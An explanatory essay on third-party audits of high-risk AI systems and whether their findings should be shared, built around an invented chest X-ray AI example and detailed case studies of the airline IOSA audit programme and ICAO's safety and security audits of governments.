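# Third-party audits of high-risk AI systems and the restricted sharing of their results

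## What a third-party audit is and why its findings may be withheld

In a third-party audit, a body independent of both an organisation and its customers examines the organisation, or something it makes or runs, against criteria stated in advance. Company accounts and airlines are audited this way every year, and researchers and governments now propose the same for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems whose failure or misuse could seriously harm people (EU law defines the term more narrowly). Every audit ends in a report. Many industries use restricted sharing, in which approved readers receive the results under conditions and everyone else gets a summary or nothing.

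Whether restricting access to an audit's findings is a good idea depends a lot on what each reader could do with the report. Suppose a company sells a hospital an AI system that reads chest X-rays and flags suspected tumours, and a third party audits the system. The example and all its numbers are invented.

### Audits and their neighbours

An audit is first-party when the company's own quality staff examine how the company built and tested the system. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a shared vocabulary from two international standards bodies, specifies that the audit is still first-party if the company hires an outside consultant and controls the consultant's work. An audit is second-party when the hospital, which has an interest as a user, sends its own people to examine the company before signing a contract. A third-party auditor is not under the company's control and has no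 interest as a user.

Regulators are hard to place in this scheme. ISO/IEC list consumer-protection regulators among the second parties because they represent users, while ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classes statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. The X-ray company probably cares more about a regulator's power to punish it than about which label applies.

The word "audit" itself is loose in AI. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, complains that people use auditing, evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) interchangeably. The X-ray system shows why the differences are worth keeping:

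- An **evaluation** measures something. Testers run 10,000 X-rays with known diagnoses through the system and count the tumours it misses.
- An **inspection** compares a thing with requirements. An engineer visits the radiology department and checks that the installed version and its settings are the approved ones.
- An **audit** takes the miss rate as one piece of evidence and asks whether the company meets its obligations more widely. Do the test images resemble this hospital's patients? Does anyone investigate a miss?
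- A **certification** is a statement, issued by a third party afterwards, that the company has met the requirements.

ISO/IEC also allow inspectors to judge against general requirements, so the distinction between inspection and audit is unclear in practice. The distinction between audit and certification is clearer, and it matters for secrecy because a hospital that sees only the certificate learns that the company passed, but not how narrowly. Accreditation is the same type of statement as certification, but in it an oversight body vouches that the auditor is competent and impartial.

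### From criteria to report

An auditor starts from criteria, which can come from laws, technical standards, contracts or the company's own policies. They must be specific enough for a company to fail, such as "Test every new version on patients from five hospitals before release" rather than "Be trustworthy." *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), suggests questions an AI audit should cover, including whether the system suits the setting where people use it and whether someone with real authority, and no direct part in building it, reviewed it.

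The next element is scope, meaning the versions, sites and period the audit covers. An audit is easy to rig by narrowing its scope. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable AI models, that a narrow scope lets a company technically keep its commitments while leaving serious risks unexamined. For example, an audit of the X-ray model alone would not reveal that radiologists had started ignoring its alerts. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the report to list what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access.

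The auditor's access covers the model, the test records and the staff. A company worried about sharing its most sensitive material can let only part of the audit team see it, on company premises and under a non-disclosure agreement. If the company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

The auditor then gathers evidence, almost always by sampling, because time is limited. Say she reads 40 of the company's 900 complaint files, interviews six engineers and reruns the accuracy test. Finding no problems in those 40 files would not establish that the other 860 were clean. She may also adjust her standards after seeing the data, which is why Brundage and colleagues recommend writing down the questions, measures and pass marks beforehand.

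In seven of the 40 files, a radiologist had reported a missed tumour and the company had closed the complaint without analysing it. The criteria require an analysis. That is a finding: a recorded conclusion that the company has not met a requirement. (In the formal vocabulary of ISO's guidelines, a requirement that the company does meet counts as a finding too, but in ordinary use the word means a shortfall.)

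The audited company can then reply. It might point out, for example, that two of the seven files were duplicates. A fair process lets the company correct such errors, but it also lets the company haggle over the wording of the conclusions, unseen by outsiders. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose putting the replies on record with the auditor's answers and sending persistent disputes to arbitration. ISO also asks auditors to report unresolved disagreements.

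Corrective action means removing the cause of a finding. Reopening five complaints, for example, would not remove the cause if nobody on the complaints desk can read an X-ray. Someone should later check that the company has fixed the cause, but ISO treats this follow-up as a stage that does not always apply, and places it after the report has gone out. An auditor can therefore complete an audit according to ISO's process while the fault remains, and the report may contain only a promise to fix it.

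The report sets out the audit's scope, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them. It should also state an assurance level, meaning how much confidence the conclusions deserve given the auditors' access and work. For AI, the report needs something like an expiry date too. Brundage and colleagues point out that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the system.

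### The possible readers

Brundage and colleagues sort the readers of an audit report into tiers. The audited organization's board and senior executives get the full report, as do regulators in some cases. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a version with protected details lightly redacted. The public gets a standard summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, which the auditor attests is fair.

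The hard cases are the outsiders in between, who would act on the details if they had them. The hospital would want to know about the unanalysed complaints immediately, since it could ask a second radiologist to check every scan that the system clears. An insurer could raise the company's premium. A peer, meaning another maker of X-ray software, may have the same gap in its complaints handling and could learn the most from the finding, but it is also the reader the company would least like to have. Any of these could become a vetted party, approved in advance to read results that the public does not see. Patients, who have the most at stake, are usually the last to be considered.

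### The arguments for and against withholding

The obvious reason to withhold audit findings is to protect trade secrets. An auditor who has examined a company's training data and design choices could reveal years of its work to a rival. ISO makes confidentiality one of its seven principles of auditing and tells auditors not to use what they learn against the auditee's legitimate interests. Confidentiality is a good reason to cut design details from a report, but a poor reason to hide that a company ignores complaints, since that information is embarrassing but hardly a trade secret.

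Security is a stronger reason to withhold findings. If the auditor finds that a faint pattern added to an image makes the system overlook a tumour, publishing the pattern before the company has repaired the fault would help anyone who wants to cause harm. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse their models to make chemical or biological weapons. Test questions also need protection, because the test no longer gives a reliable result if a developer trains its model on them.

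The candour argument for withholding findings is that engineers will tell an auditor less if they expect their words to be published. There is less evidence for this than its popularity suggests. NTIA cites a prediction by BSA, a software industry association, that forcing companies to publish their internal assessments would make those assessments less thorough, and a similar prediction by an insurers' association. Both are forecasts about self-assessment, not outside audits, and BSA's members would be among the companies that had to publish. An outside auditor can look where the company would prefer not to, but she still depends on what the engineers choose to tell her, so some of the concern applies to outside audits too.

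Fear of lawsuits also gives the company a reason to keep the auditor away from its files. A written finding that the company closed complaints about missed tumours would be strong evidence for a patient's lawyer. Auditors fear lawsuits too, because a company could sue over a good-faith report that sharply lowered its share price. Brundage and colleagues think this could lead auditors to turn down the riskiest systems, where an independent audit is most useful.

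However, withholding a finding can also hide a danger. While the report stays with the company's board, the hospital keeps trusting the system, and the people best placed to protect patients don't know they need to act.

Secrecy also shields the auditor from scrutiny. If outsiders can't see how she chose her 40 files, they can't tell whether the audit was careful or lazy. NTIA calls disclosure of scope and method critical to an audit's credibility. But the public need not do the checking. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could inspect audits and revoke accreditation. If such a body existed and did its job, it would answer the objection without publishing any findings.

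It would not answer the objection about pressure. Fixing the complaints desk costs money, and the company can put it off if nobody else knows about the problem. Bogen argues that outside pressure depends on assessors being free to choose their questions and describe what they find, and she counts control over disclosure as one of the things that determine how independent an assessment is. On that view, a company's power to veto publication weakens the audit itself, even if the auditor is honest.

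Auditors can resolve some of the conflict by withholding a sensitive detail while disclosing that it exists. Under *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information*, in the US Government Accountability Office's standards for government audits, auditors who leave something out should disclose the omission and explain the circumstances. They should also consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal illegal practices, and reword the report if readers might draw the wrong conclusion. A summary of the X-ray audit could mention a security weakness, omit the method of attack, and still describe the complaints problem in full.

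### The 2021 proposal for independent audits of AI

*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to turn these ideas into a working scheme for AI. Its 20 authors included engineers from NASA, an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re and a former chairman of the US board that investigates transport accidents. They thought the AI ethics principles that organisations kept publishing did little without enforcement, so they proposed independent audits built on three requirements.

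The first is a risk assessment before anyone uses the system. The X-ray company would list what could go wrong, for which patients, and what it has done about each risk. The second is an audit trail, kept by a recorder like an aircraft's black box. In a medical device, it would store time-stamped keypresses and sensor data so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. Falco and colleagues add that an investigation also needs witnesses and people to interpret the evidence. The third is adherence to local rules, since a system may fall under a city's privacy law and a health regulator's requirements at once. Falco and colleagues would give each industry a national oversight board to settle doubtful cases.

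Their model is financial accounting. A process open to all interested parties would turn laws, guidelines and good practice into "binary (compliant/non-compliant)" audit rules. Pass-or-fail rules are easy to compare and make it harder to persuade an auditor to change a finding. NTIA reports that ForHumanity, a non-profit whose director is one of the paper's authors, also prefers binary rules because auditors may be liable for false assurance.

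Someone has to write the rules before an auditor can apply them. An auditor can check whether a company logs every reported miss, but can't say whether its system misses too many tumours in young women until someone sets a limit. Falco and colleagues admitted in 2021 that the specifications, a sort of building code for automated systems, did not yet exist. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) still described a gap between principle and practice, and in 2026 Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for the most capable AI systems. They also worry that fixed rules encourage companies to satisfy the rules and forget their purpose.

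The 2021 proposal relies on insurers, courts and government agencies for enforcement. Insurers could refuse to cover a company without an audit. Courts could treat an audit as part of the care a reasonable company takes. Agencies could fine or close companies that don't comply, though the authors would begin with incentives such as tax breaks while regulators learn. They also suggest compensation without proof of fault, similar to workers' compensation, so that developers can learn from mistakes "rather than hiding them for fear of litigation".

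Falco and colleagues promise that audits will protect companies' intellectual property from "excess transparency", but they also call for mandatory public disclosure of anonymised incident data, including near-misses. They want disclosure to go further than it does in aviation, where, by their account, disclosing individual incident reports is voluntary and the public sees only approved analysis of pooled data.

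Read charitably, Falco and colleagues would keep designs confidential and release incident records with the names removed. But they also want the records to be detailed enough to explain failures. A record that explains a missed tumour would probably include the type of image, the software's settings and what appeared on the screen. If only three companies sell such software, a rival or a patient's lawyer could work out whose it was. Removing enough detail to prevent that would also remove much of what researchers need. Falco and colleagues don't say who would decide how much to remove, and they set no rule for who may read the audit report itself. Their three enforcers would have to read a good deal of it, and companies already have reason to fear two of them, the insurer and the court.

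## Airlines: the IATA Operational Safety Audit

Airlines have shared confidential audit reports with one another for more than twenty years. The practice grew out of code-sharing, in which one airline sells seats on another's flight under its own flight number. Passengers who book with one airline may then fly with another, so the airline that sold the ticket wants to know how its partner trains pilots and maintains aircraft. Airlines used to check by sending their own auditors to each partner, an arrangement called a second-party audit.

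The number of such audits grows quickly with the number of airlines. If 20 airlines all sell seats on each other's flights, each has 19 partners to audit. A full round then takes 20 × 19 = 380 audits, and each airline receives 19 teams that mostly want to see the same manuals. If a single auditor examines each airline once and the partners read the report, 20 audits are enough.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade association of more than 370 airlines, set up the shared audit, called the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). IATA task forces wrote the standards in 2002 and 2003, and the programme began in 2003. By May 2026, 449 airlines were on the registry of those that had passed, according to an IATA fact sheet (2026). Of these, 94 were not IATA members. Members must stay on the registry to keep their membership.

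Each audit replaces fewer others than the 20-airline example suggests. *Delving Into IOSA* (Rosenkrans, 2010) gives IATA's estimate that 1,004 completed audits had spared airlines 1,810 others. That is 1.8 per audit, compared with 18 in the example, presumably because most airlines have only a few partners who would otherwise have audited them. IATA now puts the total at over 6,400. Both totals are estimates by IATA, which runs the programme. For its sister programme, which audits the companies that load and service aircraft on the ground, 21 airline groups themselves reported cancelling 446 audits in 2024.

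IOSA only partly fits the definition of a third-party audit. IATA's members are both the airlines being audited and the customers who read the reports, and IATA loses a member whenever it removes one from the registry.

### From standards to registration

The standards manual contains 916 standards covering eight areas, from flight operations and maintenance to cargo and security. An airline has to show that it has written down each required procedure and that its staff follow it.

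Most of the standards come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation. Where a standard draws on both European and American regulations and the two differ, IATA's *IOSA Program Manual (IPM)* (2024) tells drafters to follow the less stringent one. Jim Anderson, then IATA's senior audit adviser, told Rosenkrans's symposium audience that IATA had to avoid requirements that a large share of the world's airlines couldn't meet. IOSA goes beyond the law in places, but often through recommended practices, which airlines can decline to adopt. One example was a programme to reduce runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle strays onto a runway in use.

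In 2010 an airline chose its auditor from eight accredited firms, and the firm could sell it consulting during a preparatory visit before the audit. Under the 2024 manual, only IATA conducts audits, and it picks the team. The airline still pays the full cost, now to IATA. The airline can reject one auditor without giving a reason if it does so at least 90 days before the audit.

IATA requires new auditors to have at least five years' experience in airline operations and to have conducted ten aviation audits. Those who audit flight operations must also hold an airline pilot's licence. All new auditors take IATA's course, watch a qualified auditor cover their subject, and then audit it themselves under supervision. After qualifying, they normally have to conduct three audits a year, pass an annual refresher test and be evaluated every two years. Auditors may not audit an airline if they have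 advised it in the past two years, have a financial interest in it, or have a close relative who works there.

Before the visit, the airline audits itself against the published checklist. Three weeks ahead, it sends IATA a list matching each standard to a passage in its manuals. US Airways told the 2010 symposium that full-time staff spent six to eight months preparing for each audit. The visit now takes at least 30 auditor-days, while US Airways expected 25, with five auditors for five days. It must take place in a week when the airline is flying, because the auditors also observe operations such as flights and simulator sessions. IATA can end the audit if the airline obstructs the team or puts undue pressure on it.

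A finding is a failure to meet a standard. A failure to meet a recommended practice is an "observation", which the airline need not fix. The number of findings varies widely. Anderson had seen airlines with more than 400, and Nick Lacey, of one of the accredited audit firms, had seen first audits with none and one with over 200. Anderson attributed the difference mostly to preparation. If he was right, a low count partly reflects how well an airline prepared for the audit, as well as how safe it is.

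The deadlines for corrective action are easiest to follow with dates. Take an airline whose first audit ends with a closing meeting on 1 March 2027:

- By 15 April 2027, 45 days later, it must agree a plan with IATA that deals with the root cause of every finding.
- By 1 March 2028 it must have put the plan into effect, and an IATA auditor must have checked the evidence. If it misses this date, the audit no longer counts towards registration.
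- On 1 March 2029 its registration expires, however long the repairs took, because the 24 months run from the closing meeting.

An airline that takes the whole year to fix its findings therefore gets only one year on the registry, which gives it an incentive to finish sooner. The audit requires follow-up, unlike ISO's guidelines, and an airline cannot join the registry while any finding is still open.

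A registered airline undergoes a renewal audit, normally in the last 180 days of its registration, and IATA removes it from the registry if it hasn't closed its findings by the expiry date. But the airline can stay registered with an open finding if IATA extends the deadline by up to 120 days for circumstances outside the airline's control, or accepts a temporary fix for up to 180 days. Between audits, the airline must tell IATA within 30 days about accidents, penalties from a regulator, serious financial trouble and similar events. IATA can then order an extra audit at the airline's expense.

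### Who can read what

Once IATA has checked the audit report, it becomes the airline's "sole and exclusive property". IATA acts as custodian and keeps the official copy on its online platform. The report contains a summary, the sources of information, the completed checklist and a record of each corrective action, so a reader can see what the auditors found and how the airline dealt with it.

Anyone who wants to read an audit report, such as a prospective code-share partner, applies to IATA. If the airline that owns the report consents, the applicant signs a non-disclosure agreement with IATA, and IATA gives them access. IATA refuses any applicant subject to laws that could force the report's disclosure, even if the airline would have agreed.

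| Reader | What the reader can see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Whether the airline is on the registry, with any notes on its status | None |
| Another airline or interested company | The full report | Application, the airline's consent, a non-disclosure agreement |
| A regulator | The full report | A stated reason and the airline's consent |
| Readers of IATA's pooled statistics | Totals that identify no airline | IATA's discretion |

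Outside the formal procedure, an airline may let a visitor read the report on its premises, or discuss the contents, as long as no copy leaves. It may also give a copy to a regulator or a court where national law provides for this, but it must notify IATA.

The public can learn very little from the registry. Its notes can show that a registration is provisional or suspended, or that the airline has a temporary fix in place, but not what the fault is. A new airline must close every finding before it is listed, so one that began with no findings looks the same as one that began with 150. IATA seems content with this, and it discourages airlines from advertising that they had no findings. That is sensible if the count depends so much on preparation, and if advertising a count of zero would give airlines a reason to argue with auditors over every finding.

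Under the manual, an airline that relies on a partner's IOSA report bears the same responsibility as if it had done the audit itself, and it must keep monitoring the partner. In 2010, United Airlines told the symposium that it also audited code-share partners itself in the years between IOSA audits, while British Airways said that it might never need to audit a registered partner. The reduction from 380 audits to 20 depends on airlines using IOSA reports in place of their own audits.

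The consent rule is probably not a serious weakness between airlines, even though the airline with the worst report has the strongest reason to refuse. Anderson said that releasing the report was in the airline's interest in the overwhelming majority of cases, and Mark Lennon of British Airways said he very rarely had reason to deny access. A partner that is refused can assume the worst and drop the deal, or insist on sending its own auditors, so an airline that wants the partner's business has to show the report. Passengers don't have this leverage because airlines don't negotiate with them individually. In 2010 it was unclear how much leverage regulators had.

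### Private audits and public regulators

In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York. Colgan was on the IOSA registry, having completed its corrective action plan in September 2007. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, later learned that Colgan's regulator knew little about the audit.

According to Rosenkrans, Deborah Hersman, the board's chairman, described the case at its symposium on code-sharing in October 2010. Auditors from both IOSA and the Department of Defense had found that Colgan's programme for checking its own operations was ineffective. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspector responsible for Colgan knew about the audits but had no copies of them. He said the IOSA findings were minor. The board was concerned because an effective internal programme might have caught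 problems with pilots' training records.

The crash might not have been prevented even if the inspector had read the report. The auditors had identified the weakness, and Colgan had closed the audit's findings to IATA's satisfaction more than a year before the accident. But the case does show that a regulator's inspector could form a view of an audit he had never read, while a code-share partner could have seen the details under the consent rule.

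The board also worried more broadly that if private audits became a force parallel to government oversight, and only current or prospective partners saw the results, officials might know less about safety than the airlines did. Hersman asked why IOSA was necessary at all, and whether the regulatory standard was insufficient or too slow to change. She also asked whether regulators routinely requested and received the reports.

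The airlines answered that IOSA covered things regulators did not. Lennon said the regulatory structure dated from a different time and took a different approach. For instance, regulators in most countries did not oversee the ground handling of aircraft. Some speakers said regulators typically didn't ask for access. Michael Quiello of United said he sent the FAA a signed statement that a partner had passed, not the whole report. John Duncan of the FAA said an inspector's knowledge of IOSA findings depended on the inspector's relationship with the airline, and that inspectors had no training or guidance on how the programme related to their duties.

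Anderson replied for IATA that IOSA "was never meant to be 'pseudo-regulatory'". He said its standards were voluntary and that it could complement what regulators do by law, but he acknowledged in the same discussion that some states had made IOSA compulsory for all their airlines. The FAA already accepted IOSA registration in place of a US airline's own audit of a foreign partner. The FAA also assessed IATA's audits of code-share partners and audited IATA itself, which is close to the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI.

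Since then IOSA has become more closely tied to regulation. FlightGlobal reported that the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had agreed to give IATA data from its spot checks on foreign aircraft at European airports, about 11,000 a year, in exchange for IOSA results. Each airline had to authorise the sharing of its own results in both directions. EASA linked the deal to its new system for approving foreign airlines that want to fly to the EU.

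Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) signed its own agreement in 2017. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Australia’s CASA Gains Access to IATA Safety Audits*, CASA planned to use IOSA reports when assessing foreign airlines that wanted to fly to Australia, and it expected to see Australian airlines' reports too. The parties did not release the terms, so outsiders could not tell whether an Australian airline could refuse to share its report.

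IATA now lists agreements with 31 aviation authorities that acknowledge IOSA's benefits. The FAA uses IOSA when approving foreign code-share partners, and China's regulator uses it in its guidance on auditing such partners. EASA uses it when authorising foreign airlines, and EU authorities can take it into account when deciding how often to inspect an airline. Few of these uses strictly require an airline to register. But when a regulator accepts registration as evidence, an airline without it has more to prove, and one that withholds its report from the regulator is likely to be asked why.

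Anderson's reply therefore still holds, but only narrowly. IATA cannot ground or fine an airline. Yet IATA (2023) has called on regulators to incorporate IOSA into their oversight programmes, and an audit that governments rely on when making decisions has some regulatory force, whatever IATA intended. The manual still requires the airline's consent before IATA shows a regulator the report. That rule suited a private arrangement between business partners, but it is harder to defend when a government is deciding whether to let the airline fly.

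### The move to risk-based audits

For most of IOSA's history, auditors checked every airline against every applicable standard. IATA began replacing this approach in 2022 and dates the programme's transition to 2024. It now ranks each standard as high, medium or low priority, first for the whole industry and then for the individual airline. In a renewal audit, auditors sample standards according to these ranks. A first audit still takes place fully on site.

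IATA doesn't publish the ranks, and only the auditors who conduct the renewal see them. An airline therefore can't tell which standards its auditors will skip, so it has to prepare for all 916 instead of neglecting the ones that won't be checked.

Renewal audits also include a maturity assessment, in which auditors judge whether an airline's safety systems exist and how well they work. IATA gives the airline these results in a separate report. A code-share partner could learn more from these judgements than from a checklist, but they are easier to dispute, and the manual's description of the report that partners read does not include them.

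In 2025 IATA conducted 229 risk-based audits, which found on average twice as many non-conformities as conventional audits did, even though the auditors examined fewer standards. Focusing on an airline's likely weak points probably raised the number found per standard, but it can't easily explain a higher total, because a conventional audit covers the same weak points. More likely, auditors with fewer standards to check examined each one more closely, and IATA also changed its audit methods at the same time. Either way, the older audits that airlines used to join or stay on the registry were probably missing a good deal.

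### Do registered airlines have fewer accidents?

In 2025, IOSA-registered airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights and unregistered airlines had 2.55, according to IATA's annual safety release (2026). An accident here means, roughly, a death or serious structural damage to an aircraft of at least 5,700 kilograms in commercial service.

The gap has existed for years. AVIONEWS's *IATA (2). IOSA and regional highlights and safety in Africa* gave rates of 0.96 and 4.11 when the registry had 381 airlines. FlightGlobal reported IATA's figures for 2015 and the previous five years.

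| Period | Registered | Unregistered | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2010s | 0.96 | 4.11 | 4.3 | AVIONEWS |
| 2010–14 | 1.48 | 4.99 | 3.4 | FlightGlobal |
| 2015 | 1.14 | 3.23 | 2.8 | FlightGlobal |
| 2022 | 0.70 | 2.82 | 4.0 | IATA |
| 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 | 2.6 | IATA |

(Accidents per million flights. IATA revised its definition of an accident in 2023 and 2025, so the rows are not strictly comparable with each other.)

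Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in accident rates between registered airlines and others. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) attributes 30 of the year's 51 accidents to registered airlines, which flew 3.7 times as many flights as the others. If accidents happen independently and at random, these counts are consistent with underlying rates of about 0.7 to 1.4 per million flights for registered airlines and about 1.6 to 3.9 for the others, ranges that don't overlap.

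Deaths are too rare for a single-year comparison to mean much. IATA's measure of fatality risk, which is based on the share of people on board who die, was zero for unregistered airlines in 2024 and 0.45 per million flights in 2025. In the 2024 figures alone, unregistered airlines looked safer than registered ones.

The accident rates don't show that IOSA makes airlines safer, although IATA says it "is demonstrated to improve safety performance". Registered and unregistered airlines already differed before any audit. An airline that volunteers to be audited against 916 standards probably took safety seriously already, and one that can spare staff for six months of preparation can probably also afford good training. The membership rule makes the groups harder to compare, because it puts every eligible IATA member on the registry. So do airlines that don't complete the process. Lacey's firm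 made many preparatory visits to airlines that never came back for the audit, and the airline with over 200 findings missed its deadline. Such airlines stay in the unregistered group or return to it, and their accidents count towards its rate.

Registered and unregistered airlines also fly different aircraft. Turboprops, which are typically smaller propeller aircraft on short routes, had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 1.03 for jets. IATA states that unregistered airlines fly mainly turboprops, but its own totals imply about 3.7 million turboprop flights worldwide and 8.2 million flights by unregistered airlines, so turboprops made at most about 45% of those airlines' flights. The difference in fleets could still matter a lot. Suppose unregistered airlines had flown every turboprop flight, and each type of aircraft had accidents at its worldwide rate. Unregistered airlines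 would then have had about 2.4 accidents per million flights and registered airlines about 1.0, which is nearly the whole gap even if the audits had no effect.

That assumption is too generous, because IATA members also fly turboprops, and do so more safely than other airlines. Over 2021–25, their turboprops had 1.16 accidents per million flights, against 3.70 for all turboprops. Aircraft type therefore does not fully explain the difference in accident rates. It may still be a proxy for other factors, such as rougher runways and weaker regulators. In 2025, Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights and North Asia had 0.16, a far larger gap than that between registered and unregistered airlines.

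A code-share partner choosing between two airlines can use IOSA registration as evidence of safety, even if registration only identifies airlines that were already safe. A government considering making IOSA compulsory needs to know how much the audit itself improves safety, because the airlines it would force to join are the ones that chose not to. An airline that fixes 200 findings probably becomes safer, but the government can't determine from the accident rates how much safer.

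A better test would follow the same airlines before and after they joined, and adjust for fleet, region and finances. IATA's published comparisons do none of this. The countries that made IOSA compulsory could provide another test, because airlines there did not choose whether to join. IATA could also check whether airlines with more findings later have more accidents. It holds both the audit reports and the accident data, and its manual permits such research if the results are statistical and identify no airline. Outside researchers would first need consent from each airline whose report they wanted to read.

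## Governments under audit: ICAO's safety and security programmes

IOSA auditors examine airlines, while ICAO, a UN agency, audits the governments that license the pilots and inspect the aircraft. ICAO used to show its safety reports only to the state concerned, but it now publishes a score for nearly every country. It also audits airport and airline security, and it still shows those detailed findings only to the audited state. Because ICAO runs both programmes, comparing them gives some idea of the effects of publication.

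### From private assessments to public scores

Governments care about each other's regulators because aviation crosses borders. ICAO's *Transition to a Comprehensive Systems Approach for Audits* (2004), a paper for the Assembly of member states, explains that a pilot trained in one country flies all over the world, and an aircraft maintained in one country flies over many others. *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*, a reference article, traces ICAO's audits to the 1992 Assembly, where members worried that some states seemed unable to oversee safety.

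ICAO first tried voluntary assessments, which its Council, a smaller governing body, approved in June 1995. They began in March 1996. According to ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011), only the assessed state received the report, while other members got a summary of where it departed from ICAO's standards. Within two years the assessors had found many deficiencies. In autumn 1998 the Assembly adopted Resolution A32-11, which made audits regular and mandatory for all states from January 1999 and called for greater transparency.

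Warwick wrote that the new programme gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers, putting the word in quotation marks. FlightGlobal reported that members agreed nobody should use the audits for anything but safety, to prevent commercial exploitation. Presumably they feared that a government would use a bad audit as a pretext to keep out a rival's airline.

The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) at first covered pilot licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. In 2004 the Assembly extended it to all safety-related standards, with an audit of every state at least once every six years.

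Publication came later. According to ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025), a 2006 conference recommended public access to appropriate audit information. A 2010 conference asked ICAO to work out how to tell the public about the most serious problems, so that people could make "an informed decision" about flying. Later that year, the Assembly affirmed in Resolution A37-5 that information on states' safety performance should reach the travelling public as well as other governments. This is hard to reconcile with the 1998 agreement, since informed passengers may well choose another country's airline.

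### How ICAO obtains consent

Although the audits are mandatory, ICAO can't audit a state until the state signs a memorandum of understanding. If a state refuses, ICAO reports the refusal to the Council and all the other members. By signing, the state also agrees in advance that ICAO will show the final report to every member. An airline, by contrast, can read its IOSA report before deciding who else may see it.

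ICAO has little power over states beyond exposing their failures. Because states are sovereign, it leaves decisions about corrective action to them. According to ICAO's record of a 2004 committee debate, the chairman's view was that failing to meet a standard does not in itself breach the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty. But the Convention requires ICAO's Council to report to all states when one of them fails to carry out the Council's recommendations.

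By the end of 2024, 187 of the 193 member states had received a safety audit, according to ICAO (2025). Delay is a bigger problem than refusal. Between 2022 and 2024, states had ten safety activities and 34 security activities postponed, and they asked to postpone about 30% of security audits. Many of these requests came too late for ICAO to audit another state instead. An advisory group proposed that a request to postpone a safety audit could lead to a formal demand for information and then, if appropriate, to a safety warning. ICAO says its latest manual addresses the proposal.

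ICAO chooses the audit team, sets the scope and pays for the team's travel, unless the state has requested the audit. It can't afford to employ all the auditors it needs, so it borrows experts from governments. Like IATA, ICAO belongs to its members and also audits them.

### What the score measures

Auditors work through a list of protocol questions and mark each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. The audits of 2022–24 used 790 questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of oversight. Elements 1 to 5 cover what a state needs before it can carry out oversight: aviation law, detailed regulations, a functioning authority, qualified staff and technical guidance. Elements 6 to 8 cover the oversight work of licensing, surveillance and resolving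 safety issues.

A country's effective-implementation score is the share of applicable questions that the auditors marked satisfactory. Suppose 90 of the 790 questions don't apply to a country, for instance because it builds no aircraft. If it satisfies 476 of the other 700, its score is 476 ÷ 700 = 68%, which is about the world average. If it then fixes 14 deficiencies, its score rises to 490 ÷ 700 = 70%.

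All questions count equally, which makes the score easy to calculate but a bit misleading. One question is whether the state makes designers of landing approaches keep their documents, and another is whether it ensures that someone checks those approaches for obstacles. A state loses the same amount for failing either, though only the second failure is likely to cause a crash. ICAO therefore marks some questions as priorities, including the one about obstacles, and calculates a separate score for them. It also calculates a separate score for elements 6 to 8.

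### Significant safety concerns

A state with a low score may have chronic problems, but a significant safety concern is more urgent. It means that a state is letting an airline or other holder of an authorisation use it without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation.

*Discussions on SSC and CAP*, a set of training slides by Singh from ICAO's Asia-Pacific office, gives anonymised examples. In one, a foreign airline had designed a country's landing approaches in 2013 using criteria other than ICAO's. During a validation flight, the airline saw obstacles that were missing from its database and strongly advised the authorities to survey the area, but they published the approaches without a survey. ICAO recommended suspending all of the country's instrument approaches until someone had checked them.

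Singh also sets out the procedure. If each step takes as long as the rules allow, it runs as follows:

- **Day 0:** The audit team finds the problem and tells the state at once, so the state can start fixing it.
- **Day 15:** An ICAO committee has confirmed or dismissed the concern. If it confirms the concern, it notifies the state.
- **Day 30:** The state has replied with evidence of what it has done. If the committee accepts the evidence, the matter ends there.
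- **After day 30:** If the committee finds the action insufficient, ICAO tells all member states through a restricted website and a bulletin.
- **About day 120:** If the concern has stayed open for 90 days after that, ICAO names the state on its public website.

According to Business Recorder's *Licensing and training*, Pakistan's aviation authority received a notice describing this sequence when the country failed to resolve a concern about pilot licensing.

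An ordinary audit report takes far longer. Under the 2011 manual, ICAO has 90 days to draft it, the state has 45 days to comment, and the final version is due 165 days after the closing meeting. Until then, only ICAO and the state have access to the results.

At the end of 2024, nine safety concerns remained open in six states, which ICAO names: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

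### The security programme

ICAO launched the Universal Security Audit Programme (USAP) in 2002. Its auditors examine airport security, including passenger screening, cargo and access to restricted areas. ICAO withholds the report from "any entity other than the audited State", citing the special sensitivity of security information. For instance, a finding that nobody checks the catering trolleys at a particular airport would show an attacker where to hide a bomb.

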